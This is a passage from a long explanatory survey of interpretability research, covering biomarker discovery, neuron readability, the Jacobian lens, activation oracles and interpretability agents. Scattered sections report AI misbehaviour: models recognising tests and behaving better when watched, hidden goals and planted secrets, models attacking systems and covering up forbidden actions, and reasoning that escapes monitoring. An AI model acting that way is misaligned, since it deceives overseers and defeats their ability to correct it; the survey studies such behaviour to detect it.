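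The formula scored 0.78, which is the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen patient above a randomly chosen healthy person. Guessing would score 0.5. A similar formula based on methylation scored only 0.55, and one based on the types of cell the DNA came from scored only 0.54. A formula combining all three kinds of measurement scored 0.84, but it scored 0.51 for Parkinson's disease, so it doesn't seem to detect brain disease in general.

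With 25 people, these figures are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for fragment length runs from 0.56 to 0.95, and the one for methylation from 0.29 to 0.79. The test therefore provides some evidence that fragment length is informative, but little that it is better than methylation. Goodfire also acknowledges that length might predict the disease only because it is correlated with something else, such as how the samples were collected. Establishing a biological cause would require laboratory experiments.

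Both companies have a commercial interest in the result. Prima Mente wants to develop a diagnostic test, and Goodfire sells this kind of analysis. Goodfire presents Prima Mente as a customer that needed specific biomarkers to move towards approval by US regulators. Goodfire's sales page, *Life Sciences*, calls the work "the first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model, which seems too strong for a result tested on 25 people. Thomas McGrath, who co-wrote the chess study, now works at Goodfire. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* presents both projects as examples of the company's mission to learn from AI systems.

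Larger tests should be more informative than the companies' descriptions, and Goodfire reported that validation in larger groups was under way. According to Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News' *Prima Mente Unlocks Early Stage Alzheimer's Diagnostics with Epigenome Model*, Prima Mente is also running longitudinal studies, which follow people over time and might show whether the fragments change before symptoms appear.

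Work on genome models has so far produced fewer clearly new findings. Evo 2 is an Arc Institute model trained on DNA from many forms of life. Goodfire broke its activations down into features and found that their geometry reflected the tree of life, which shows how species are related by descent. This work, published in *Nature*, rediscovered something biologists already knew, but it is a useful check that the method can find real biological structure.

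In another project, with the Mayo Clinic, Goodfire used a genome model to predict which genetic variants cause disease. It reports the best results so far on 839,000 variants in ClinVar, a public database, and has published predictions for all 4.2 million variants there. Researchers can check individual predictions against patients and experiments. But accurate predictions don't yet explain how the variants cause disease, and the project doesn't show that anyone has learned a new biological concept from the model.

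### New words for machine concepts

Unlike fragment length, AlphaZero's concepts had no existing names. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) proposes creating new words for such cases and argues that a familiar word can mislead. In 2017, OpenAI found a single unit in a language model that tracked whether a product review was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the unit represents what people mean by sentiment, although it may differ in ways nobody has checked. An unfamiliar name would remind researchers that they still have to find out what the unit represents.

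One objection to coining words for machine concepts is that people could describe any such concept in existing words, at length if necessary. Hewitt and colleagues accept that this may be possible, but point out that houses would be hard to talk about if everyone had to describe them in full each time. Short words are also easy to combine, as in "houseboat" and "courthouse". This is a good argument for naming a concept that people already understand, but it doesn't show that naming a concept helps people to understand it.

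Their method adds a new word to a language model's vocabulary. The model represents each word, or part of a word, as a list of numbers called an embedding. The researchers write prompts that contain the new word and pair each prompt with a better and a worse response. Training adjusts the new word's embedding so that the model favours the better responses. The other weights stay fixed, so the model behaves exactly as before on text that doesn't contain the word.

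Two of their experiments taught human concepts to Gemma, one of Google's openly available models. In one, a new word replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a certain length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met the length requirements when the researchers used the ordinary word, but often did with the new one. In the other, the new word meant "different from before". The researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9 and measured how likely it was to find the right one. Without the new word, Gemma nearly always guessed 5 or 7, so it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number after 100 guesses, while random guessing would reach 69% after ten. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

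A third experiment went in the other direction, from the machine to people. Gemma wrote several responses to each request and scored them. The researchers used the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to train a word for what Gemma rates as good. When asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive one. When asked for one that was "extremely not" good, it refused and warned about hazardous ingredients. This fits its scores, which were often lowest for refusals.

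The effect was modest. Gemma rated the "extremely good" responses 3.8 out of 5 on average and the "extremely not good" ones 3.2. More importantly, the experiment tested whether the model responded to the word, not whether people understood it. A person can use the word to invoke the concept, but still has to work out from the responses what it means.

Another way to find out is to ask the model. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (2025), a follow-up study, researchers trained a word that made a small version of Gemma answer in a single sentence. When they asked the model for synonyms, its suggestions included "lack", which seemed to have little to do with short answers. But when the researchers used "lack" in place of the new word, it had a similar effect. They call this a machine-only synonym. The model's answer was accurate in that the word worked, but the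 researchers learned this only by testing it, and the answer would have misled anyone who read it as ordinary English.

### Letting the model teach

Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose agentic interpretability, in which the model itself teaches a person how it works over a long conversation. It keeps track of what the person knows, offers explanations without being asked, and adapts them to the person's mistakes. For example, a language model that played chess like AlphaZero could detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with long-term positioning, and design puzzles to suit. This example is a thought experiment, and the paper doesn't report any trials.

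The grandmasters could look at AlphaZero's continuations but couldn't ask why their own move was worse. Schut and colleagues suggest letting players try moves against AlphaZero to see how it responds, which might help even without a conversation.

To test whether the teaching has worked, Kim and colleagues suggest having the learner predict whether the concept applies to new cases. If someone has been learning which responses a model rates as good, the examiner shows them new responses, asks which ones the model would rate as good, and compares their predictions with the model's ratings. For a chess concept, the learner would judge new positions. Unlike the test in the AlphaZero study, this test can include cases where the concept doesn't apply.

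The learner's accuracy would need a baseline. If a model calls 80% of responses good, a learner who always predicts "good" will be right 80% of the time without having learned anything. Researchers would have to compare the learner's accuracy before and after the conversation. They should also test people who have seen the same examples but not talked to the model, since the examples alone might explain any improvement.

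Such tests are expensive, and each conversation goes differently, so Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of human learners during development. This has the same weakness as AlphaZero's student network, because another model may follow an explanation that a person can't.

The main objection to agentic interpretability is that a model may be wrong about itself. Kim and colleagues accept that models do not know why they behave as they do, and compare them to native speakers, who talk fluently but often can't explain the grammar they use. A model might similarly play a brilliant chess move and give a plausible reason that had nothing to do with it. The prediction test offers some protection, since a false explanation should lead to wrong predictions somewhere. An unfaithful explanation can still pass, though that would matter little to someone who only wants to learn a chess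 idea.

A model with a hidden aim could also teach chess accurately while leaving out that aim. Testing the learner on chess positions would not reveal the omission. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend inspecting the model's internals directly for high-stakes questions, such as whether it is deceptive.

They also suggest combining the two, in what they call "open-model surgery". Researchers would change the model's activations while talking to it and ask it to explain what had changed. If its account didn't match their change, they would have reason to distrust its other explanations. It should be difficult for a model to keep up a false account through many changes, but the check works only if the researchers understand what their changes do. The better a model is at deceiving people, the more researchers would have to know about its internals before relying on anything it taught them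 about itself.

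## Whether present methods hold up on the largest models

Since about 2023, interpretability researchers have tried to split large language models into parts with one meaning each and trace how the parts interact, as they had done for networks that do modular addition. By December 2026, teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic had both turned to more modest goals. But in October 2026, one of the field's early researchers argued that the main obstacle to the original plan had been a misunderstanding.

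### Superposition

The simplest way to understand a network would be to look at its neurons, the individual units in its layers, and find out what each one responds to. This worked for some neurons in early image models, but others seemed to respond to several unrelated things. One responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

The leading explanation was superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own pattern across several neurons. For example, a network with two neurons could represent three features with the patterns (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are three arrows spaced evenly around a circle. To check for a feature, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching number in the feature's pattern, adds the results and ignores negative totals. If only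 the first feature is present, it scores 1 and the other two score −0.5, so the layer reads it correctly. If the first two features are both present, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and each of those features scores about 0.5 instead of 1. The scheme therefore works well only if the features rarely occur together.

Both neurons in this example would look polysemantic, because each is active for more than one feature. On this theory, the features that share a neuron may be unrelated, so looking at single neurons reveals very little. Researchers would first have to recover the underlying patterns. Sparse autoencoders seemed ideal for this because they look for a large dictionary of patterns, only a few of which are present at once.

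### What went wrong with sparse autoencoders

An autoencoder only approximates a network's activations, so the network performs worse when researchers replace the activations with the approximation. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that doing this at a single layer usually made a language model predict text only as well as a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Tracing a circuit requires autoencoders at several layers, which could reduce performance further.

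Most papers made the damage look smaller by reporting it on a linear scale. A rise in loss from 1.5 to 2.0 is much worse than a rise from 4.5 to 5.0, because the last improvements in a model's predictions take far more training than the first. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's interpretability team, replied that it is hard to convert a loss into an amount of computing power, but agreed with the general point. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) still describes the approximation error as significant, with "no signs of going away". This error is a serious problem for understanding an inventive system, because the abilities that disappear first may be the ones that older models lacked.

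The features also depend on how long researchers make the dictionary and how strongly they penalise the use of many patterns at once. A short dictionary might have one entry for cars, while a longer one has separate entries for sports cars, taxis and car doors. Two autoencoders that start from different random numbers can also learn partly different dictionaries from the same activations. These dictionaries are not necessarily wrong, but it is hard to tell which one, if any, lists the concepts the network uses.

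Google DeepMind's team spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. It first tried to improve the trade-off between accuracy and the number of patterns in use, but later concluded that it had learned little from this about whether the method was useful. It learned more by trying the method on practical tasks. Contrary to the team's prediction, a classifier built from a few autoencoder features mostly did not handle unfamiliar data better than an ordinary probe. Autoencoders also did poorly at unlearning, which means removing chosen knowledge from a model.

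Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that autoencoders are good at suggesting unexpected hypotheses about a model, but that simple probes beat them when the researcher already knows which concept to look for. Nanda's team credits autoencoders with helping to reveal that models represent whether they know facts about a person or thing, and with extracting a hidden goal that other researchers had trained into a model.

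That is useful for studying inventions, where the important concept may have no name. In the Alzheimer's project, Goodfire had expected methylation, but an autoencoder pointed it to fragment length. But a method that suggests good hypotheses can still miss others, so it is much less useful for showing that a model has no hidden aim.

### The case for reading neurons directly

Nick Cammarata, now at Goodfire, argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that researchers never needed to untangle networks. Cammarata helped create the evidence for superposition. In 2019, Cammarata and Chris Olah studied InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, and found a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into a group of dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in spare room among the dog neurons so that later neurons could read it back. Cammarata now reports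 that no later neuron reads that combination, and knows of no other published circuit with the right structure.

The cat-and-car neuron may have an ordinary explanation too. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks this neuron was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share.

The strongest evidence in the essay comes from retraining InceptionV1. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata kept the training data and network size the same but made changes to the architecture that other researchers had developed to help deep layers learn. In the retrained network, 99–100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

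Cammarata also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smallest versions represented broader categories, with one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had neurons for particular kinds. If networks use superposition because they run out of neurons, neurons in the smallest versions should instead have combined the most unrelated things. *David Africa's Shortform* (Africa, 2026) also reports from the essay that layers Cammarata reduced to very few neurons still seemed interpretable, and that sparse autoencoders mostly found copies of neurons that were already there.

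This is good evidence against the standard account of InceptionV1, but weaker evidence about inventive systems. InceptionV1 learns to sort photographs into categories that people chose and named, which is an obvious reason for its last layers to match human concepts. That reason doesn't apply to a network that learned from DNA or from playing games against itself.

For language models, the essay gives estimates from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata counts these two sides, or poles, separately:

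- About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- About 2–4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3. Earlier estimates were far lower. In 2023, a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI found that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. But the models, the tools and the standard for "interpretable" have changed since then, so it is unclear from these figures how much of the improvement comes from the networks themselves.

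The new percentages depend heavily on what counts as one job. One neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A strict rater might count these as three jobs, while a generous one would count them as one. Some of the neuron's activations seemed unrelated but turned out to come just before the word "boat". An earlier tool had missed this because it looked only at the preceding text. Cammarata warns against treating the percentages as precise and says early reviewers wanted at least a rough number.

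### Recursive generalization

Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to a process the essay calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then also "diy", and later "do it yourself". The last phrase doesn't contain "iy", so someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

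Superposition implies that the features a neuron responds to are connected arbitrarily, while recursive generalization implies that each connection has a reason, which researchers can find by watching the neuron during training. Cammarata did this with the neurons that were hardest to interpret in a retrained copy of the original InceptionV1, and found that they had expanded to respond to closely related features.

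A risk is that, given a few intermediate steps, people could probably link almost any two topics after the fact. Records from training help because they show which steps the neuron actually went through. Researchers could also show raters a mix of real histories and invented ones, made by joining the functions of different neurons, and see whether the raters can tell them apart.

### What later tests found

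In November, Goodfire published more detailed measurements of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026). This model contains many sub-networks called experts and sends each token to a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most of what the neurons do therefore seems to depend on a small number of strong activations.

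Still, even a rise that small could cancel much of a new model's advantage over its predecessor.

Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and write short descriptions of them. In one of several tests of these descriptions, another model read a description and predicted whether the neuron would fire in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. This comparison is fairly easy. For a neuron described as responding to Colorado, most random passages would be clearly unrelated, whereas passages about Utah would be harder to rule out.

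In another test, a model used the description to estimate a neuron's activation at each token. The researchers switched the neuron off where it normally fires strongly and substituted the estimates. This repaired 73% of the damage that such a substitution could repair. Using the agents' descriptions, a model could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. Descriptions that merely summarised familiar examples would probably not have made this possible.

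The descriptions were most accurate for the strongest activations, and Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that some neurons really do have unrelated jobs.

Their measurements of sparsity came from one model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a post by pseudonymous researchers, tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needs per token to keep the rise in loss to the same 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, but a smaller share of their total. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the number rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest, while the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. The number also rose with size in the three other families of models that don't use a mixture-of-experts design, though in one of them by a factor of only 1.4.

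Even if each of those neurons had a clear description, there would be far too many for a person to read. At 286,000 neurons per token, a 50,000-token proof would involve about 14 billion neuron activations. People would need a way to find the few that mattered to the new idea. The post doesn't test whether the neurons are interpretable, but a separate study of Cammarata's 90% estimate is planned.

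Descriptions also have to hold for unfamiliar text. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests testing them on nonsense, attempts to get around a model's safety training, and made-up patterns that the model has to learn from the prompt itself. By the post's standard, an explanation should predict the model's behaviour better than reading the prompt does. Testing on unfamiliar text matters for inventions because a neuron with a clear role in ordinary text might have a different one in an original proof.

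Two Anthropic researchers, Shone and Dunlap (2026), reached conclusions closer to Cammarata's in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to a model's output as well as what makes them fire. One neuron in a Llama model was active for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it was adding "John". Using the Jacobian lens, a tool for translating internals into words, they estimated that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of sampled cases.

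Researchers have found that they usually have to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong, but that these neurons mostly represent related concepts, so the fact is still readable even though it is spread out.

Neurons have been less impressive on practical tasks. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did, and they helped an auditor find hidden behaviours that researchers had trained into models. Like autoencoders, neurons seem most useful when nobody has labelled examples of what to look for.

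### Naming neurons and explaining computations

Researchers can know what every neuron in a network responds to without knowing how the neurons work together. In the dispute over card shuffles, the rival teams largely described the same parts but disagreed about the algorithm.

Besides naming neurons, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons make a neuron fire and how later ones use its output. But an explanation of an invention would have to connect many such steps, often across thousands of tokens. According to *Media Monitor*, Cammarata accepts that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter, and thinks some people have taken the essay's claims too far.

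The distinction may also explain why experts give such different figures. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work, and wrote that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90% because the two measure different things. Most neurons could have a recognisable main function even if people understood almost none of the computations that combine them.

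Christopher Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch and said that it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Nanda found it interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture significantly. The charge that it was little more than a hunch was fairer in October, before the November measurements tested parts of the hypothesis directly. Potts still seems largely right that the problems are no easier for anyone who needs a complete explanation.

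Goodfire sells interpretability, so it also has a commercial interest in the idea that networks are readable. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed buying or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. This commercial interest is a reason for other groups to repeat the 90% estimate, with raters who don't know which result would favour the hypothesis.

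### Changes of direction at Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in December 2025 that it had given up complete reverse-engineering as its main goal. It now chooses problems that seem important for making advanced AI safe and measures progress on tasks with a clear result, such as finding a goal that other researchers have hidden in a model.

The team gives two main reasons. The first is that models now do things worth studying directly, such as recognising when they are being tested. The second is that the team was disappointed by the progress of more ambitious work, including its own, and found that most existing techniques work poorly on large models that reason at length and use tools.

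Its main example comes from Anthropic. When the company tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%, partly because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers measured how its activations differed between a prompt about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted this difference from its activations as it ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, which didn't require understanding how the model recognised tests.

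The result fits the argument about complex systems that Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott made in AI Frontiers, since the method works on a broad pattern of activity and ignores the mechanism behind it. In the Alignment Forum discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a commenter who appears to be Hendrycks calls the disappointing results of the earlier approach "entirely foreseeable". But those results have at least two possible explanations: networks may be too complex to reduce to simple mechanisms, or researchers may have spent years studying them with the wrong tool, as Cammarata believes.

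If every neuron had one clear job, some of the obstacles that Google DeepMind lists would disappear, but others would still make an invention hard to trace. One is self-repair, where other parts of the network may compensate for a component that researchers disable, which hides what the component was doing. Another is that a model's behaviour increasingly depends on random choices of tokens, long exchanges and the results of using tools.

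Nanda now doubts that interpretability can give strong assurances. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with him, writes that Nanda sees no path to deeply and reliably understanding what AI systems are thinking. This is a much bigger problem for ruling out a hidden aim than for learning an invention. The Sonnet example shows that partial understanding can still be very useful.

The team considers complete reverse-engineering one bet among several and doesn't claim it is impossible. Another commenter in the Alignment Forum discussion objects that important scientific discoveries often come from curiosity, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned theirs around their practical effects. Others reply that most progress comes from smaller steps. The objection is stronger for inventions than for urgent safety work, because a company about to release a model can't wait for a theory of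 how networks reason, as mathematicians can.

Anthropic's team described a similar change a year later in *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026). The team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable parts. It now gives more attention to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and to describing models at other levels of abstraction.

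Lindsey's reasons include several recent incidents. Models have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to find out quickly what the model was "thinking" and what led to its decision. Such an investigation is easier than searching a whole model for aims that have never affected its behaviour, because it starts from a known event.

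### Reasoning that models do not write down

Another reason Lindsey gives is that a model's written reasoning may become less informative. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

For example, a model that multiplies 17 by 24 step by step might write 17 × 20 = 340 and 17 × 4 = 68, then add them to get 408. Anyone can check these steps. If the model writes only "408", any intermediate results exist only in its activations. It might also have used a different method, and a reader couldn't tell which from the text.

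This makes internals more important for understanding inventions in two ways. A written proof might leave out how the model came to try the central idea, which is often what mathematicians most want to learn. More of the inventing may also happen within single passes, where interpretability tools can examine it, instead of being spread across the text. But a pass that does more work is probably harder to explain. Researchers showed that a single pass of the chess network represented future moves, but they did not show how it found them.

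Neither the neuron studies nor Google DeepMind's work on autoencoders followed a language model's internals while the model was making an original discovery. The Alzheimer's analysis comes closer because it found a signal that nobody had systematically used for the disease, but it examined a trained model's classifications rather than a line of reasoning.

A developer that has kept the model's weights and the full text of a successful run could attempt such a reading afterward, by feeding the text back through the model and recomputing the activations at every token. Researchers could then test which features in the passage just before the new idea, when removed, make the model less likely to write that idea. They could compare the results with those from unsuccessful runs on the same problem, and from a weaker model that reads the same text but gives the next step a low probability.

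## Ways to translate internals into language or programs

Recomputing the activations behind a new proof would give thousands of numbers per layer for every token. People can't learn much from these numbers until something turns them into words or code. Researchers have tried translating activations into text, having AI agents run experiments on a network, building networks simple enough to read directly, and replacing a network with a program.

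### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic published in July 2026, takes the least compute of these methods. It takes the activations at one layer of a language model and lists the words they make the model more likely to produce, either immediately or later in the text.

A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads this list and adds to it. After the last layer, the model multiplies the list by a fixed table of weights to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens, an older tool, applies the same table to the list at earlier layers. This works fairly well near the end of the network but often gives nonsense in early layers, where the model represents information differently.

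*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* explains how the new lens corrects for this. The researchers calculated how a tiny change to each number at one layer would change each number at the last layer, both for the same token and for later ones. They averaged these effects over 1,000 texts:

*J* = average of ∂*H* / ∂*h*

Here *h* is the list at the chosen layer and *H* is the list at the last layer. To read a particular activation, they calculate

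lens(*h*) = softmax(*W* · norm(*J h*))

where *W* is the model's own table of weights, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into probabilities.

As a simple example without the rescaling, suppose a layer has only two numbers. On average, raising the first by 1 raises the score of "spider" by 2 and leaves "France" unchanged. Raising the second by 1 lowers "spider" by 1 and raises "France" by 3. If the two numbers are 4 and 1, "spider" scores (4 × 2) − (1 × 1) = 7 and "France" scores 1 × 3 = 3, so "spider" comes first in the readout.

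The lens can show steps that the model never writes down. When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 how many legs the animal that spins webs has, "spider" appeared in the middle layers, although it was in neither the question nor the answer. When they swapped the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. In 50 similar two-step questions, such swaps produced the answer that fit the new concept 70% of the time for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% for the smaller Haiku 4.5. When Opus 4.5 calculated (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 without showing its work, 21, 42 and 49 reached the top of the readout in successively later layers.

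The paper compares these words to the global workspace, which in a theory from neuroscience makes a small part of the brain's information available to many processes at once. For a typical concept, the part of an activation that the lens can read accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, but it had most of the effect on the model's reports.

Other processing bypasses this workspace. The researchers showed the model a Spanish passage and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the workspace. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model answered Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The paper suggests that well-practised behaviour may not depend on words the lens can read. This seriously limits the study of inventions, because a model trained on millions of mathematics problems might carry out some of its best steps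 without using such words.

An improved version, the J++ lens, followed in October. Some positions in a text give very noisy estimates, which distort the average. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, sort activations into groups, calculate a separate *J* for each, and combine these using learned weights that mostly discard the noisy groups. They report that the new lens shows intermediate steps more reliably, but call the finding preliminary.

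### New concepts in an old vocabulary

Both lenses can identify only concepts that correspond to a token in the model's vocabulary. Even "prompt injection", an established term for hiding instructions in text that a model reads, appears as two separate entries. A concept that nobody has named might appear as loosely related words, or not at all.

The lens also doesn't show how the words fit together. If a language model had discovered the pizza method of adding numbers, the readout might include "middle", "line" and "opposite". All three would be accurate, but few people could work out the method from them.

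Preliminary evidence from Alibaba's Qwen models suggests that a lens can miss a concept simply because the model's vocabulary has no single token for it. Qwen models have many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. When researchers built a Jacobian lens for one of these models, tokens meaning "what does this mean" appeared at ambiguous lines of text, such as the first line of a poem. Weakening these patterns seemed to make the model worse at recognising what kind of text it was reading.

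Researchers can add entries for longer phrases or coin new words, but they first have to suspect that the concept exists. They could look for such concepts where the readout makes no sense, but the workspace paper acknowledges that these readouts could be noise, concepts without a one-token name, or meaningful content that researchers fail to recognise.

The problem is worse for networks that don't produce language. AlphaZero's network outputs only a probability for each move and an estimate of how good the position is, so a similar lens could describe its concepts only in those terms.

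### Decoders that write sentences

A sentence can describe a concept that has no name. *Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) trained language models to answer questions about another model's activations. The oracle starts as a copy of the model under study. Researchers insert that model's activations into the oracle's prompt in place of a few tokens and add a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" They trained the oracle on about a million examples with known answers, including questions about the model's instructions and which words came before or after the text that produced the activations.

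They then tested the oracles on models with planted secrets. One test used 20 models that other researchers had trained to hint at a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. On the other tasks, it did at least as well as earlier interpretability methods, though a method that used only the model's text beat it on one.

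An oracle's answers can be hard to use. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) reports that about half of one set of oracles' free-text answers on safety tasks were too generic to check. A question can also suggest its own answer. If someone asks whether a model was using symmetry, an oracle might answer yes because that is plausible. And a "no" may only mean that the oracle can't read the concept. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes what an activation contains from what an oracle can put into words, and studies oracles that can't report particular concepts.

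Natural language autoencoders avoid leading questions by not asking any. In the method of Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, one copy of the model describes an activation in words. A second copy reads only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation. Training rewards both for reducing the average of

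‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²

where *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the reconstruction. Always guessing the average activation would explain 0% of the variation, and a perfect reconstruction would explain 100%. The trained pairs reached 60–80%.

This approach can uncover things that nobody would have thought to ask about. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model persistently represented the user as a native Russian speaker, long before it wrote any Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

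The descriptions also contain many false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description included the name of a chronicle that does not appear in the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading descriptions for their general themes and giving more weight to claims that recur across neighbouring tokens.

A description can be false and still allow a good reconstruction. In a later experiment on a small Qwen model, researchers started the training with deliberately false descriptions. After training, the pair of networks explained 68% of the variation, almost as much as a normally trained pair at 70%, but fewer than 1% of its claims were true. The reconstruction may have stayed good partly because even the false descriptions usually quoted the last word of the text correctly. Only about 8% of the normally trained pair's claims were true, though larger models do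 much better. The experiment shows that two networks trained together can pass information to each other in descriptions that would mislead a human reader.

Current decoders seem weakest at following a line of reasoning, which is what people would most want them to do with an invention. Researchers tested openly available decoders on competition mathematics problems that the models had to answer immediately. The descriptions sometimes included the right formula or an intermediate value, but they rarely formed a coherent solution. For the 763 problems that a Gemma model got wrong, the decoder gave a reasonably clear description of the mistake only twice. The researchers couldn't rule out that the decoder had guessed the problem and the answer, then made up a plausible method to connect them.

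### Agents that test hypotheses

An AI agent can investigate a network with the same experiments people use, instead of translating an activation directly. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* gives the agent a circuit's location and some example inputs and outputs. The agent writes code to observe each component's activity, proposes what the component does, and designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the test refutes the proposal, the agent tries another one.

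The benchmark started with 84 short programs and used networks trained to carry them out with known components, so every part had a correct answer. One of several scores measured whether the agent put each component into the right one of five categories, such as "indicator" for a part that marks certain tokens. Two language models also judged the agent's description of each component and its account of what the whole circuit does. The benchmark used the lower of the two judges' scores, and these largely agreed with human ratings on a sample.

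| Model running the agent | Component categories right | Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | Circuit's task identified | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

These results are less impressive than they look. One category covers 72 of the 163 components, so an agent that always chose it would score 44%. The average circuit has only two components. The agent running on Claude correctly explained eight of ten components in a circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model.

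The stronger models usually proposed reasonable hypotheses but often failed to test them properly because their plans were incomplete or their code was faulty. Newer models are much better at writing code, so these June 2026 figures probably understate what agents can do now. In November, agents described individual neurons well enough for another model to predict much of the neurons' activity, although that is easier than explaining how components work together.

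Scoring agents against published explanations is less reliable. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, ran an agent on six circuits that people had already explained, and its explanations often matched the published ones. But the model behind the agent had apparently memorised at least one of the published results and could guess others from superficial clues. An agent that designed its own experiments did no better overall than a model that received a fixed set of results and wrote its explanation in one go.

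The published explanations weren't always right either. Researchers had described one attention head as attending to the previous token, but in 150 ordinary texts it gave that token the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that notices this loses points if the score rewards agreement with the published explanation.

For a new invention, there would be no published explanation to memorise, but also no expert answer to compare with.

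### Networks trained to be legible

Another approach is to make the network easier to read. In most networks, each unit connects to nearly all the units in the next layer. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), OpenAI researchers trained language models in which almost all the weights were zero. The sparsest had about one nonzero weight in a thousand, so each unit had few connections to trace.

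The researchers tested these models on simple programming tasks, such as closing quoted text with the same kind of mark that opened it. They removed parts of the model until they had the smallest circuit that could still do the task. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those from ordinary models that predicted text equally well. In the quotation circuit, one unit detects quotation marks and another detects whether they are single or double. An attention head uses the first unit to find the opening mark and the second to copy its type.

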